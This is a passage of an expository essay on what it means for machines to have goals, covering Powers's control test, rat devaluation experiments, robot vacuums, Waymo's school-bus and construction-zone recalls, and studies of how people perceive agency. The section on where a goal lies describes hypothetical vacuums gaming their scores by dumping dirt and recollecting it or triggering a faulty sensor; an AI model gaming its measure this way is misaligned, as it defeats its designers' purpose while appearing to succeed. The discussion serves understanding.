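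The handle always affected all four bars, so an observer watching only the hand could not tell which one the subject had chosen. But one bar stayed almost still while the others wandered. When Powers covered that bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, while covering the others made no difference. In these experiments, the correlation between the positions of the controlled bar and the handle was usually below 0.1. The correlation between the handle and the invisible disturbance was above 0.99 in magnitude, because the hand moved just enough to cancel the disturbance.

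Some simple algebra shows how strong the cancelling can be. Let d be the change that a disturbance alone would cause, and x the change that actually occurs. The system responds to x, and its response changes the quantity by a further Gx, where G is called the loop gain and is negative if the response opposes the change. So

x = d + Gx, and therefore x = d / (1 − G).

Powers estimated that G was typically −30 or stronger for his subjects. At −30, a disturbance that would otherwise move the bar 31 mm moves it only 1 mm. If G is 0, the system does not counteract the disturbance and the bar moves the full 31 mm.

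Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, turned the idea into a general test, which we can shorten to five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it by various amounts and in different directions, having worked out how much it should change if nothing controls it.
3. If it changes as much as expected, stop, because nothing is controlling it.
4. If it changes much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance and how the system senses the quantity.
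5. Block the sensor. If the opposition continues, it was the wrong sensor. If the quantity now changes as expected, the system was controlling it.

Powers imagined a person pushing a life-sized statue that refuses to tip over. If there is an iron rod behind it, the statue is not controlling anything, and the person failed to account for the rod. If the base tilts to counter every push, there may be a control system. When the person covers a nearby photocell, the floodlights come on but the statue still resists, so the photocell was for something else. The person then disconnects some strain gauges in the base, and the next push tips the statue.

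This handles the marble better than Nagel's condition did. Gravity and the shape of the bowl are like the iron rod. Once we include them in the calculation, the marble moves exactly as expected, and there is no sensor to block.

### What the two machines control

Jones and Mass's vacuum controls its distance from the wall it is following. If someone nudges it 5 cm away, the wall is out of range of the side sensor, so the robot veers right until the sensor detects the wall again. If nothing controlled the distance, the robot would carry on 5 cm further out. If someone pushes it towards the wall, it veers left. With the sensor disconnected, so that it never detects a wall, the robot would keep turning right until it hit something.

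The robot controls its distance from a wall, however, only while it is following one. If it is nudged during a spiral, it continues the spiral from its new position. A push of two metres might leave it circling on the open floor. What it controls directly is whether its sensor detects a wall, and the distance follows from that. If a very dark skirting board reflected too little infrared light, the robot would run closer to it or bump into it.

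The robot does not, however, control how clean the floor is. Suppose it is cleaning a 20 m² room for 30 minutes, and somebody scatters flour over the whole floor after ten minutes. The formula for random coverage predicts that the robot will cross about 95% of the floor in the remaining 20 minutes. If the flour arrives after 25 minutes, the figure is only 54%. A machine that controlled cleanliness would run for longer in the second case, but this one stops when its time is up or its battery is low. It also stops no sooner if someone has swept the room beforehand. Its movements are the same whether or not there is flour to remove.

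So the map-less vacuum controls its distance from a wall but not the cleanliness of the floor, even though it is meant for cleaning. In Powers's terms, the clean floor is a side effect. The vacuum produces it reliably only because the designers chose movements that usually cover a floor and a running time that is usually long enough.

Some vacuums have a dirt sensor in the air intake that registers particles hitting it. When the count is high, the robot goes over the spot again. If someone drops flour in front of such a robot, it stays there longer and removes more of it, but if grime covers the sensor, the robot passes over the spot only once. The robot therefore counteracts the spill, but only at the spot where it is. Flour in the next room has no effect until the robot drives over it. Dried jam that the brush cannot loosen produces no particles, so the robot treats it as clean floor.

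The designers had to program the robot to stay over dirt until the particle count falls. If its goal were just to keep the count low, it would drive away from the dirt, because that would lower the count fastest. A robot that came closer to controlling the cleanliness of a whole floor would mark the dirty places on a map, return to them, and stop only when its readings were low everywhere. Even then, it would control the floor's cleanliness only as far as its sensors could measure it.

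The car controls several quantities in the same simple way as the wall follower. If a gust of wind pushes it 20 cm sideways, it steers back to its place in the lane. It handles a blocked route differently. Suppose the destination is 600 m ahead and roadworks have closed the street. The car turns round and takes a detour that at one point puts it 900 m from the destination. A machine that always reduced the straight-line distance would have stayed at the barrier. The car can move farther away temporarily because its program compares whole routes on a map. If the next street is also closed, it will plan another route, provided there is one.

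A self-driving car whose sensors are blocked should pull over once it can no longer work out where it is, so it won't arrive. This shows that arrival depends on sensing, as the test requires. But the result is less clear than with Powers's statue, which stopped resisting the push, because engineers planned for the car to stop when its sensing fails.

### Two tests from animal learning

Powers's test shows that the wall follower controls something, but not whether the robot has any information about what its actions lead to. Animal psychologists have a stricter standard. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argued in the 1990s that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge that the action produces a certain outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. If the outcome loses its value, or the action stops producing it, the animal should act differently.

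In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested whether rats' actions depend on the value of the outcome. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then removed the lever and gave the rats injections that made them ill, some after eating the food they had earned and others after eating the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

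The design rules out simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference between them. The lever gave no food in the final test, so the rats could not have learned then, by tasting the pellets, that pressing now had a bad result. They must have learned separately that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant, and then combined the two facts.

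Adams later found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. The heavily trained rats were acting from habit, although the movement looked the same.

To test the effect of knowledge, experimenters change how far the outcome depends on the action. A common measure is

ΔP = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not).

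Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenters also start giving it food in 5% of the seconds in which it does not press, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is followed by food as often as before, but it no longer makes food more likely, and rats usually come to press less.

For a robot vacuum, the closest equivalent to spoiling the food is marking a room as off limits. If the owner does this to the kitchen on the phone, a mapping vacuum drops it from the plan at once, without having to go there first and find anything unpleasant. A bump-and-turn robot has no list of rooms to remove the kitchen from. The owner can put a beacon in the doorway, but the robot will head for the kitchen as often as before and turn back only when it meets the signal. A driverless car passes this test when a passenger changes the destination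 mid-ride. It stops heading for the old address and plans a route to the new one, even if it has never driven between the two places.

The change in behaviour shows that the stored outcome guides the machine's route, but not that the outcome ever had any value for the machine. The rat's own experience changed the value of the food, whereas the owner and the passenger directly changed an entry in the machine's memory. A thermostat might pass in the same way when someone turns down the dial, though it fails the test of knowledge because it keeps signalling for heat after the heater has broken.

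A mapping vacuum passes the test of knowledge for some outcomes but not others. If the kitchen door is shut, driving down the hall no longer leads to the kitchen. The robot records the obstacle and looks for another way, so its driving is sensitive to whether it reaches the kitchen. Now suppose the bin is full and the robot has no sensor for this. If a pass used to clean a dirty patch nine times out of ten and now never does, ΔP for cleaning has dropped from 0.9 to zero. The robot still drives up and down the kitchen and marks the room as done, so it is goal-directed with respect to covering the floor but not cleaning it.

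The car's trip passes the tests more clearly. When a road closes, driving along it no longer leads to the destination, and the car takes another road. But the same car may also have fixed responses that would fail the tests, much as a rat can have both goals and habits. We therefore have to apply them to one kind of behaviour and one outcome at a time.

### Three places where a goal may lie

When people say that a vacuum's goal is a clean floor, they may mean that the designer built it for that purpose, that something in the machine represents a clean floor as the thing to achieve, or that its behaviour tends to leave the floor clean. A well-designed machine usually has the same goal in all three senses, which is why one word seems enough.

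Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts the designer's intention first. She accepts that a machine may set goals for itself, but only as sub-goals that serve the ones people gave it. This rule is sensible for deciding who should answer for a machine's failures, which is her main concern. It is less useful for predicting what the machine will do, because the designer's intention is the same whether a robot vacuum's bin is full or empty, and it can be the same whether a machine does what its designer intended or the opposite.

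| Machine | What the designer intends | What the machine represents | What its behaviour tends to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-less vacuum | A clean floor | No desired state of the floor | A floor that it has mostly covered, by chance |
| Mapping vacuum with a full bin | A clean floor | A floor plan with every room marked as done | A floor covered in rows but still dirty |
| Driverless car | A safe trip for the passenger | A destination, and the routes to it | Arrival by whichever route is open |
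| Vacuum scored on the dirt it picks up | A clean floor | The amount of dirt picked up so far | The same dirt on the floor and in the bin by turns |

The last row is Russell and Norvig's imaginary vacuum, which scores highest by emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning up again. Suppose the room holds 50 g of dirt and the robot needs 20 minutes to collect it. Cleaning once scores 50 g, while repeatedly dumping the dirt and collecting it again allows 24 rounds in an eight-hour shift and scores 1,200 g. The robot is very good at achieving the goal it represents, but the designer gets a floor that is dirty for most of the day.

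Powers's test would detect this. If the owner threw away the dumped dirt, a vacuum that controlled cleanliness would have less to do, whereas this one would have lost its supply of dirt to collect. If its program were flexible enough, it might look for more dirt elsewhere or tip over a flowerpot to make some.

What the machine represents can also differ from what its behaviour brings about. The vacuum cannot weigh dirt, so suppose it adds up the signals from a particle sensor in its intake. If a loose screw rattles against the sensor whenever the robot drives over the door sill, the total rises without any dirt being collected. A program that looks for ways to raise the total may end up making the robot drive back and forth over the sill. The robot still represents the total as dirt picked up, but it is no longer cleaning the floor or collecting anything.

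A vacuum that dumps its dirt doesn't have to represent the score. The designers might have used the score only during training, then sold a robot that contains just the movements that had scored well. During one shift, this robot could behave exactly like one that calculates the score itself. The devaluation test would tell them apart. If the designers changed the score to reward a clean floor, the robot that calculates it could stop dumping at once, while the other would keep dumping, like the rats that had pressed the lever 500 times, until somebody retrained it.

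## When a machine's goals conflict

When a mapping vacuum's battery runs low halfway through the living room, its goal of finishing the room conflicts with its goal of recharging, which requires it to drive back to the dock. A driverless car has conflicts like this on almost every street, so the designers of both machines have to build in a way to settle them.

A machine's goals are coherent if a stable ranking resolves conflicts between them the same way in similar situations. A vacuum that returns to the dock whenever its charge drops to 15% is coherent in this respect. It would not be coherent if it sometimes kept cleaning until the battery was flat, without any relevant difference in the situation.

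A ranking can also fail by being circular. For example, a car choosing how to cross a river might rank the bridge above the tunnel, the tunnel above the ferry, and the ferry above the bridge. Whichever route it started on, another would rank higher, so it might keep turning round and never cross.

A machine's goals can be coherent without being good. Russell and Norvig's imaginary vacuum settles every conflict by choosing whatever raises its score. Because the score measures how much dirt it collects, the vacuum dumps its dirt and collects it again.

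### Fixed priorities

The simplest way to get a stable ranking is a list. In Jones and Mass's vacuum, the arbiter gives the wheels to the highest active behaviour, and cliff avoidance comes first. For a vacuum with a dock, the list might be:

1. back away from a drop;
2. return to the dock if the battery is low;
3. clean.

The order of the first two matters, because a robot that put docking first might drive down the stairs on its way to recharge. A single ranked list can't contain a cycle, but in a design like Brooks's, where each override connects two particular modules, the designer has to check that the overrides don't form one.

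With a ranked list of goals, the program never has to compare amounts, so it needs very little computing and engineers can easily check what it will do. But it always follows the higher goal, even when little is at stake. If the charge drops to 15% with one square metre left to clean, the vacuum crosses the home to its dock, recharges, and comes back for less than a minute's work.

A strict ranking of goals would work badly for the main conflicts in driving. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that always put minimizing that risk ahead of making progress would stay parked.

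### Cost functions

A cost function is a formula that scores possible actions, so that a planner can choose the one with the lowest score. For a car it might have four parts:

cost = delay + discomfort + lawbreaking + collision risk.

Each part has a weight, which sets how much it counts. In an invented example, a car is behind a double-parked van that will leave in 60 seconds. The penalties are 0.1 for each second of delay, 1 for a sharp turn of the wheel, 3 for crossing the centre line, and 10,000 times the probability of a collision.

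| Action | Delay | Discomfort | Lawbreaking | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay until the van leaves | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Pass at once | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Wait 8 seconds for a gap, then pass | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5.8 |

The car waits for the gap and passes the van. If the van were going to leave in 20 seconds, the penalty for staying would be only 2.5, and the car would stay.

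The weights set how much each goal counts against the others. In this example, crossing the line counts as much as 30 seconds of delay, and a collision as much as 28 hours. Somebody has to choose the weights or the training that produces them. The ranking is stable as long as the weights stay the same, and it can't be circular because the scores are numbers.

Designers can combine the two methods. Waymo's validation layer blocks certain paths outright, so it works like a fixed priority applied after whatever comparison produced the path. Waymo hasn't published how its software makes that comparison, but its recall filings give some clues about what happens when considerations conflict.

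### The school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. All 50 states require other drivers to stop for them, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' lights were still flashing.

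Waymo explained the fault to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be holding up that bus or another priority vehicle. In Waymo's words, the system then "reasoned that it should proceed", and the car drove on to get out of the way.

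These features were not new, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software began to classify the car as an obstruction in encounters with school buses.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses and found the fault. Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule. On 2 December, its safety board decided on a recall after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

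The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported to NHTSA 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It said the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding pedestrians had kept working as the cars went past.

A change in the software's predictions had set off the fault, and Waymo fixed it by changing the software's priorities. The software no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

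### Two explanations for one action

In a second invented example, a new prediction makes a car drive past a bus. The software gives waiting a penalty of 10 times the probability that the car is impeding the bus, and gives going a penalty of 6. If it puts that probability at 0.2, the penalty for waiting is 2 and the car waits. If a new prediction method puts the probability at 0.7 in the same scene, the penalty for waiting is 7 and the car goes, even though the weights are the same.

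A change of weights could have had the same effect. If the probability stays at 0.2 but the programmers raise the cost of impeding a bus from 10 to 35, waiting again costs 7 and the car goes. In general, it goes whenever

probability of impeding > cost of going / cost of impeding.

A bystander who sees the car drive off can infer that the probability was above this ratio, but not the value of either. If we call the probability the car's belief and the weights its goals, behaviour alone doesn't show whether a mistake came from the belief or the goals.

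More trials would help only if the testers made further assumptions. They could stop a bus where no car could be in its way and see whether the Waymo still drives past. But they control only the scene, and the software calculates the probability from it, perhaps wrongly. They could work out the weights only by assuming that the software's estimates are accurate, or work out the estimates only by assuming that the weights are the same in every scene.

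A remedy like Waymo's would correspond to a higher penalty for going, say 20 instead of 6. The penalty for waiting can never exceed 10, so the car now waits even if the software is certain that the car is in the way. This protects children near a bus however bad the predictions are. But the predictions don't change, so the same overestimate could make the car move off wrongly somewhere else. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a return to the old prediction method, although it refers to other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

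The fault could lie in either the belief or the goal. The cars had the yielding features before August without this trouble, which suggests the new predictions are to blame. But a car should wait for children to cross even if it really is in the way of the bus. The ranking of the goals seems to be the deeper fault, because even with better predictions the car would still have moved once it was actually blocking a bus. The ranking had probably been wrong for some time without anyone noticing, since at a probability of 0.2 the car waits whether the penalty for going is 6 or 20.

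The cars' behaviour also looked incoherent, since they stopped for a bus and then passed the same bus while its lights were still flashing. In the invented example, however, the ranking is stable and only the estimate changes. To tell whether two situations are alike for a machine, we need to know what the machine has calculated about them as well as what is on the street. (An observer who is free to make up the calculations can, of course, make almost any behaviour look coherent.)

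NHTSA requested this kind of evidence from Waymo in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, and for an explanation of the decision-making that led to each possible violation. If the software contains an explicit probability and explicit weights, such records can show which was wrong. An end-to-end network may contain no separate number for either. Waymo's engineers could evidently distinguish prediction from priority in their own system, at least well enough to name both in the filing.

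### Violations after the fix

School districts counted more violations than Waymo reported in its filing. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district told CBS News that it had counted 20 citations by 1 December, and pointed out that Waymo had announced its fix by then. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when children get on and off buses, but Waymo refused, according to the district.

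Waymo's figure of 12 covers only the citations it linked to this fault. If both counts are right, at least eight of the Austin citations had another cause or came from this fault without Waymo linking them to it. Schools in Atlanta reported six more cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any before the August release must have had a different cause.

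In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents that followed the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

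The later incidents don't prove that the new ranking failed. A car that doesn't detect the flashing lights will pass the bus whatever its priorities are, and in one January 2026 incident a remote worker had answered a query from the car. The number of incidents also depends on how often the cars meet school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure in its December 2025 letter, and without it nobody can tell whether the rate rose or fell. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.

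### Construction zones

In the spring of 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a problem with the cars' goals and the second with their beliefs, and the "and/or" leaves open whether one or both were involved.

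The filing is more definite about six of the cases, in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs that a ramp was closed, and drove past them. In the other seven cases, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, the cars drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo repeats the "and/or" for these cases.

News reports explain the incidents differently. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* begins by attributing the incidents in both states to a failure to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* attributes the Bay Area incidents to wrong priorities. Waymo's 2 July version of the filing doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

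Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". His account doesn't show why. The software may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have recognised it and given more weight to getting clear of the merging traffic.

The difference matters for the repair, as an example with invented numbers shows. A car is in a lane where other cars are merging, and staying there carries a penalty of 5. The penalty for moving into the next lane is the probability that the lane is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

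| Fault | Probability that the lane is closed | Cost of driving in a closed lane | Cost of moving over | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Stays |
| Wrong belief | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Moves over |
| Wrong goal | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Moves over |
| Both | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | Moves over |

If the car's recognition and priorities are both wrong, it would still enter the closed lane after engineers corrected only one of them. Correcting recognition alone would give the third row, and correcting priorities alone would give the second. Engineers who corrected only one fault might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that they had corrected the wrong one.

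Waymo told NHTSA that its new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. The software also slows the car when it "may be" in a construction zone, so the car's response depends less on identifying the zone with confidence. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to the freeways on 25 June, and had updated all the driverless cars by 29 June.

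### Closed lanes and the California ban

The incidents started again in the autumn. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Rivers reports from the recall documents that eight such incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries.

*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, attributes the eight earlier cases to cars failing to identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. This may be right, but it doesn't fully explain why a car would continue in the lane, since its sensors have much more evidence of the closure once it is among cones and machinery. The software may still have misread the scene, or it may have treated stopping on a freeway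 as worse than driving on, in which case the car might recognise every closed lane and still not stop in one.

Tiền Phong also reports that on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had already restricted where the cars could drive. The company added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then took its driverless cars off freeways altogether while it worked on a permanent remedy. A month without incidents is therefore no evidence that Waymo has corrected the cars' beliefs or goals, as with the cars it kept off roads that might flood.

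California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after three of them drove into a construction zone, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because such incidents kept happening where people were working. It told CBS News that they had recurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the incidents in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

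The department also cited the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol on 6 November, while officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared from the road. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a video in which an officer steers a patrol car into the Waymo's path. The Waymo eventually stayed back with the other traffic.

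The software may have classified the patrol cars as slow traffic, or it may have recognised them and given more weight to making progress. A third possibility, for which there is no published evidence, is that it calculated that the Waymo was in the patrol's way and tried to clear the road, much as other Waymos had done with the school buses. The car's movements in the video fit all three explanations.

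The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The department told CBS News that it would review the matter once it had evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo would therefore have to show that its software recognises a closed lane and ranks staying out of it above its other goals.

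## Why people see intentions in moving machines

Most people who watch the video of the Waymo on Interstate 280 will probably see a car trying to get past the police. Apparent agency is an observer's impression that a thing acts to achieve goals, whether or not it is an agent. The impression is a fact about the observer, so two people can agree about every movement a vacuum makes even if only one of them has the impression that it is looking for the door.

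Psychologists can therefore study apparent agency without first settling what a machine is. They change what people see and ask them to describe it.

### Two triangles and a disc

For the best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving flat cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door.

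Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 women students and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture". Thirty-three described the movements as the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who runs into a room to get away. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he".

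They told another group of 36 people to treat the shapes as persons, and the group's interpretations agreed closely. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted shelter. Because of the instruction, these results don't show how readily people treat shapes as persons unprompted.

The film's makers listed a fight and a chase among its scenes, so they presumably arranged the movements to look like these. But they also showed the film backwards to 44 more students, and 42 of them still described human actions, though the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. The students no longer agreed on the story. One saw a man imprisoned by Fate, another a jail and an executioner, and a third two parents arguing over a child. So people can see intentions even in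 movements that nobody designed to express them.

### The cues

Running the film backwards also helped Heider and Simmel to work out which features of the movement produce the impression.

One reason is self-started motion. In Heider and Simmel's film, the shapes can move on their own, but the door moves only when a shape is touching it. Every viewer therefore saw the shapes push or pull the door, whether the film ran forward or backward. Heider and Simmel expected that the door would seem to push the triangle if viewers had seen the door move by itself and had never seen the triangle do so.

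Which shape moves first also affects how people interpret a scene. In one scene the large triangle darts towards the disc, and the disc jumps to another corner before the triangle arrives. Nearly everyone in the group of 36 saw pursuit and escape. In the reversed film the disc moves first. Only four students interpreted that scene at all, and three of them saw the disc as the cause.

Whether people see a chase also depends on what they know about the moving objects. A dog running behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one seems to be following it.

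People are especially likely to see intention in a sudden change of direction if nothing has touched the moving object. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two animations of a red and a green circle. If the red circle hits the green one and the green one moves off, they look like billiard balls. If the green circle moves away just before the red one arrives, both look alive. A robot vacuum that turns back at the top of the stairs and a driverless car that moves over for a cyclist give the same cue, because both change course without being touched.

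Self-started motion alone may not be enough to make people see intentions in a machine. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011), a chapter on how people perceive robots, describes experiments by S. C. Johnson with a fuzzy object about the size of a beach ball that could move, flash and beep. Infants and adults turned to look where the object seemed to be looking, but only if it reacted to what other people did, not if it just moved by itself. The adults followed its "gaze" even though they denied that it was a true agent.

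### Roombas at home

People watch a laboratory film for a few minutes but live with a robot vacuum for years. In a study published in 2006, Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo gave Roombas to households. People named the robots and described their personalities, but Takayama notes that seven of the 14 owners formed no social relationship with theirs. Forlizzi then gave six families either a robotic vacuum or a stick vacuum. According to Experientia's *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, people treated the robotic one in social ways and cleaned more often, while the stick vacuum made no significant difference. Six families is a very small sample, but the comparison is useful because both machines do the same job and only one moves by itself.

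For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues read 760 messages on a Roomba forum and found some expression of intimacy in 188. They then questioned 30 owners from the forum, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. Of these, 21 had named their Roomba, 16 referred to it as male and none as female, and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. Three included it when asked who lived in their household.

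Sung and colleagues chose enthusiasts, so these shares are too high for owners in general. A later Georgia Tech survey of 379 owners in the United States and Canada found that about a quarter had named their vacuum and about a third had given it a gender, according to Cosmos. More than a tenth talked to it or had bought it an outfit. Jezebel's *Everyone Names Their Roomba. What Would You Name Yours?* repeats a claim by Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, that over 80% of owners name their Roomba. Angle gave no method and had a commercial interest in the claim.

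A more recent survey, *Binary hearts* (2025) by the German trade association GFU and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, covers about 4,200 users of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Roughly 2,000 of them answered about a robot vacuum or mop. GFU reports that users see 28% of the vacuums as something like a member of the family. Oliver Wyman's *Nearly half of German users consider household robots part of the family* puts the figure for electronic pets at 71%. It also reports that 63 to 66% of American users feel a strong emotional connection to their robots, compared with 28 to 38% in China and Japan. Some of that gap may come from differences in the machines or in how people answer surveys. If it doesn't, the gap shows how much the bond depends on the person.

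None of these figures measures apparent agency very well. Naming a robot doesn't show that its owner sees intentions in it, since people also name boats, and some owners in Sung's study used names to tell several robots apart. Someone can be fond of a machine without thinking it has a goal. The count of 18 owners who saw "intentions, feelings, and unique characteristics" comes closest, but that category combines seeing intentions in a robot with noticing its quirks.

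Most of the owners took the Roomba's random turns as a sign of personality, because ordinary machines move in a routine way. One man called one of his robots "more crazy" and another "more refined", even though he knew they ran the same or similar software. Some owners also considered it part of a robot's character when it got stuck on a particular piece of furniture or always missed the same spot.

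Takayama suggests that a vacuum that maps a room and cleans it in straight lines may seem more like an agent than one that wanders. She offers no measurements, and the interviews partly contradict this. Although straight lines may suggest that a vacuum has a plan, unpredictable turns suggest that it has a will. She also argues that people perceive agency more readily in something that acts against their wishes, and cites an experiment in which people made stronger claims about a robot's mental states when it cheated at a game. If she is right, a vacuum that keeps going back under the sofa will seem more like an agent than one that finishes the room without trouble.

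### In the moment and on reflection

A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) calls her robot vacuum Helen, clears things out of her way and puts her back on course when she gets lost. She writes that she treats the robot as if it were sentient, so she isn't confused about what it is. Takayama distinguishes the agency people perceive in a machine while dealing with it from the agency they attribute to it on reflection. An owner can cheer on a stuck Roomba and later say that it's only a machine.

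This matters for studies that use questionnaires, which mostly record what people think on reflection. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 things, including a Roomba, a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software, a rock, an ant and a chimpanzee. Each participant rated 13 of them, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants generally rated the artificial systems' capacity to plan and control themselves above that of inanimate objects and below that of ants. A still picture has none of the cues that Heider and Simmel identified, so these low ratings are consistent with people apologising to their vacuums.

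Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. Of the 14 artificial systems, the Roomba scored lowest on this measure and the Tesla scored highest, about the same as a chimpanzee. These scores may reflect the harm each machine can do to people as much as any beliefs about its mind.

### Capacity to act and capacity to feel

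People also distinguish two things that the word "mind" covers. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or judgement, such as which of the two characters was more capable of feeling pain.

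Two factors accounted for almost all the variation in ratings of the 18 mental capacities. Gray and colleagues called one Experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other Agency, which covers self-control, memory and planning. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, respondents placed the robot between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on Agency, but at about the level of the dead woman on Experience.

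The robot may have scored high on Agency partly because of how the survey described it. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) called Kismet "sociable" and said it perceived social signals and sent back "his own". Respondents who knew only this had some reason to rate it above a chimpanzee. The gap between its Agency and Experience scores is harder to explain this way, because the same description mentions facial expressions and babbling, which might have suggested feelings. Most people evidently don't infer that something feels because it acts, so someone who says that the car was trying to get past the van need not think that the car minded waiting.

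### A car called Iris

In the household studies the robot's movements, its usefulness and its owner's temperament all vary together. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, kept the driving constant and changed the presentation. They put 100 people in a driving simulator and assigned them at random to one of three cars:

- a normal car, which the participant drove;
- an automated car, which could control its own steering and speed, and which the experimenter explained from a script;
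- the same automated car with the name Iris, a female identity and a recorded human voice that spoke nearly the same script.

After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what would happen next and plan a route. The plain automated car scored well above the normal one, and Iris scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the plain automated car.

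The first difference reflects a real ability. A car that steers itself has to register what is around it, so participants who gave it a higher score were right. The second difference is more interesting because Iris drove exactly as the plain automated car did.

During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues measured the change in heart rate and had students rate from video how startled each person looked. People with Iris stayed calmer than people in either of the other cars. They also blamed the car and its makers less than people in the plain automated car did, though more than people who had been driving themselves. However, the Iris group's stated trust in the car did not differ clearly from that of the plain automated group. Their extra trust appeared mainly in their physical reactions, which fits Takayama's distinction.

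The experiment gave the car a name, a gender and a voice together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It does show that people can trust a car more because of features unrelated to how it drives.

### From seeming to being

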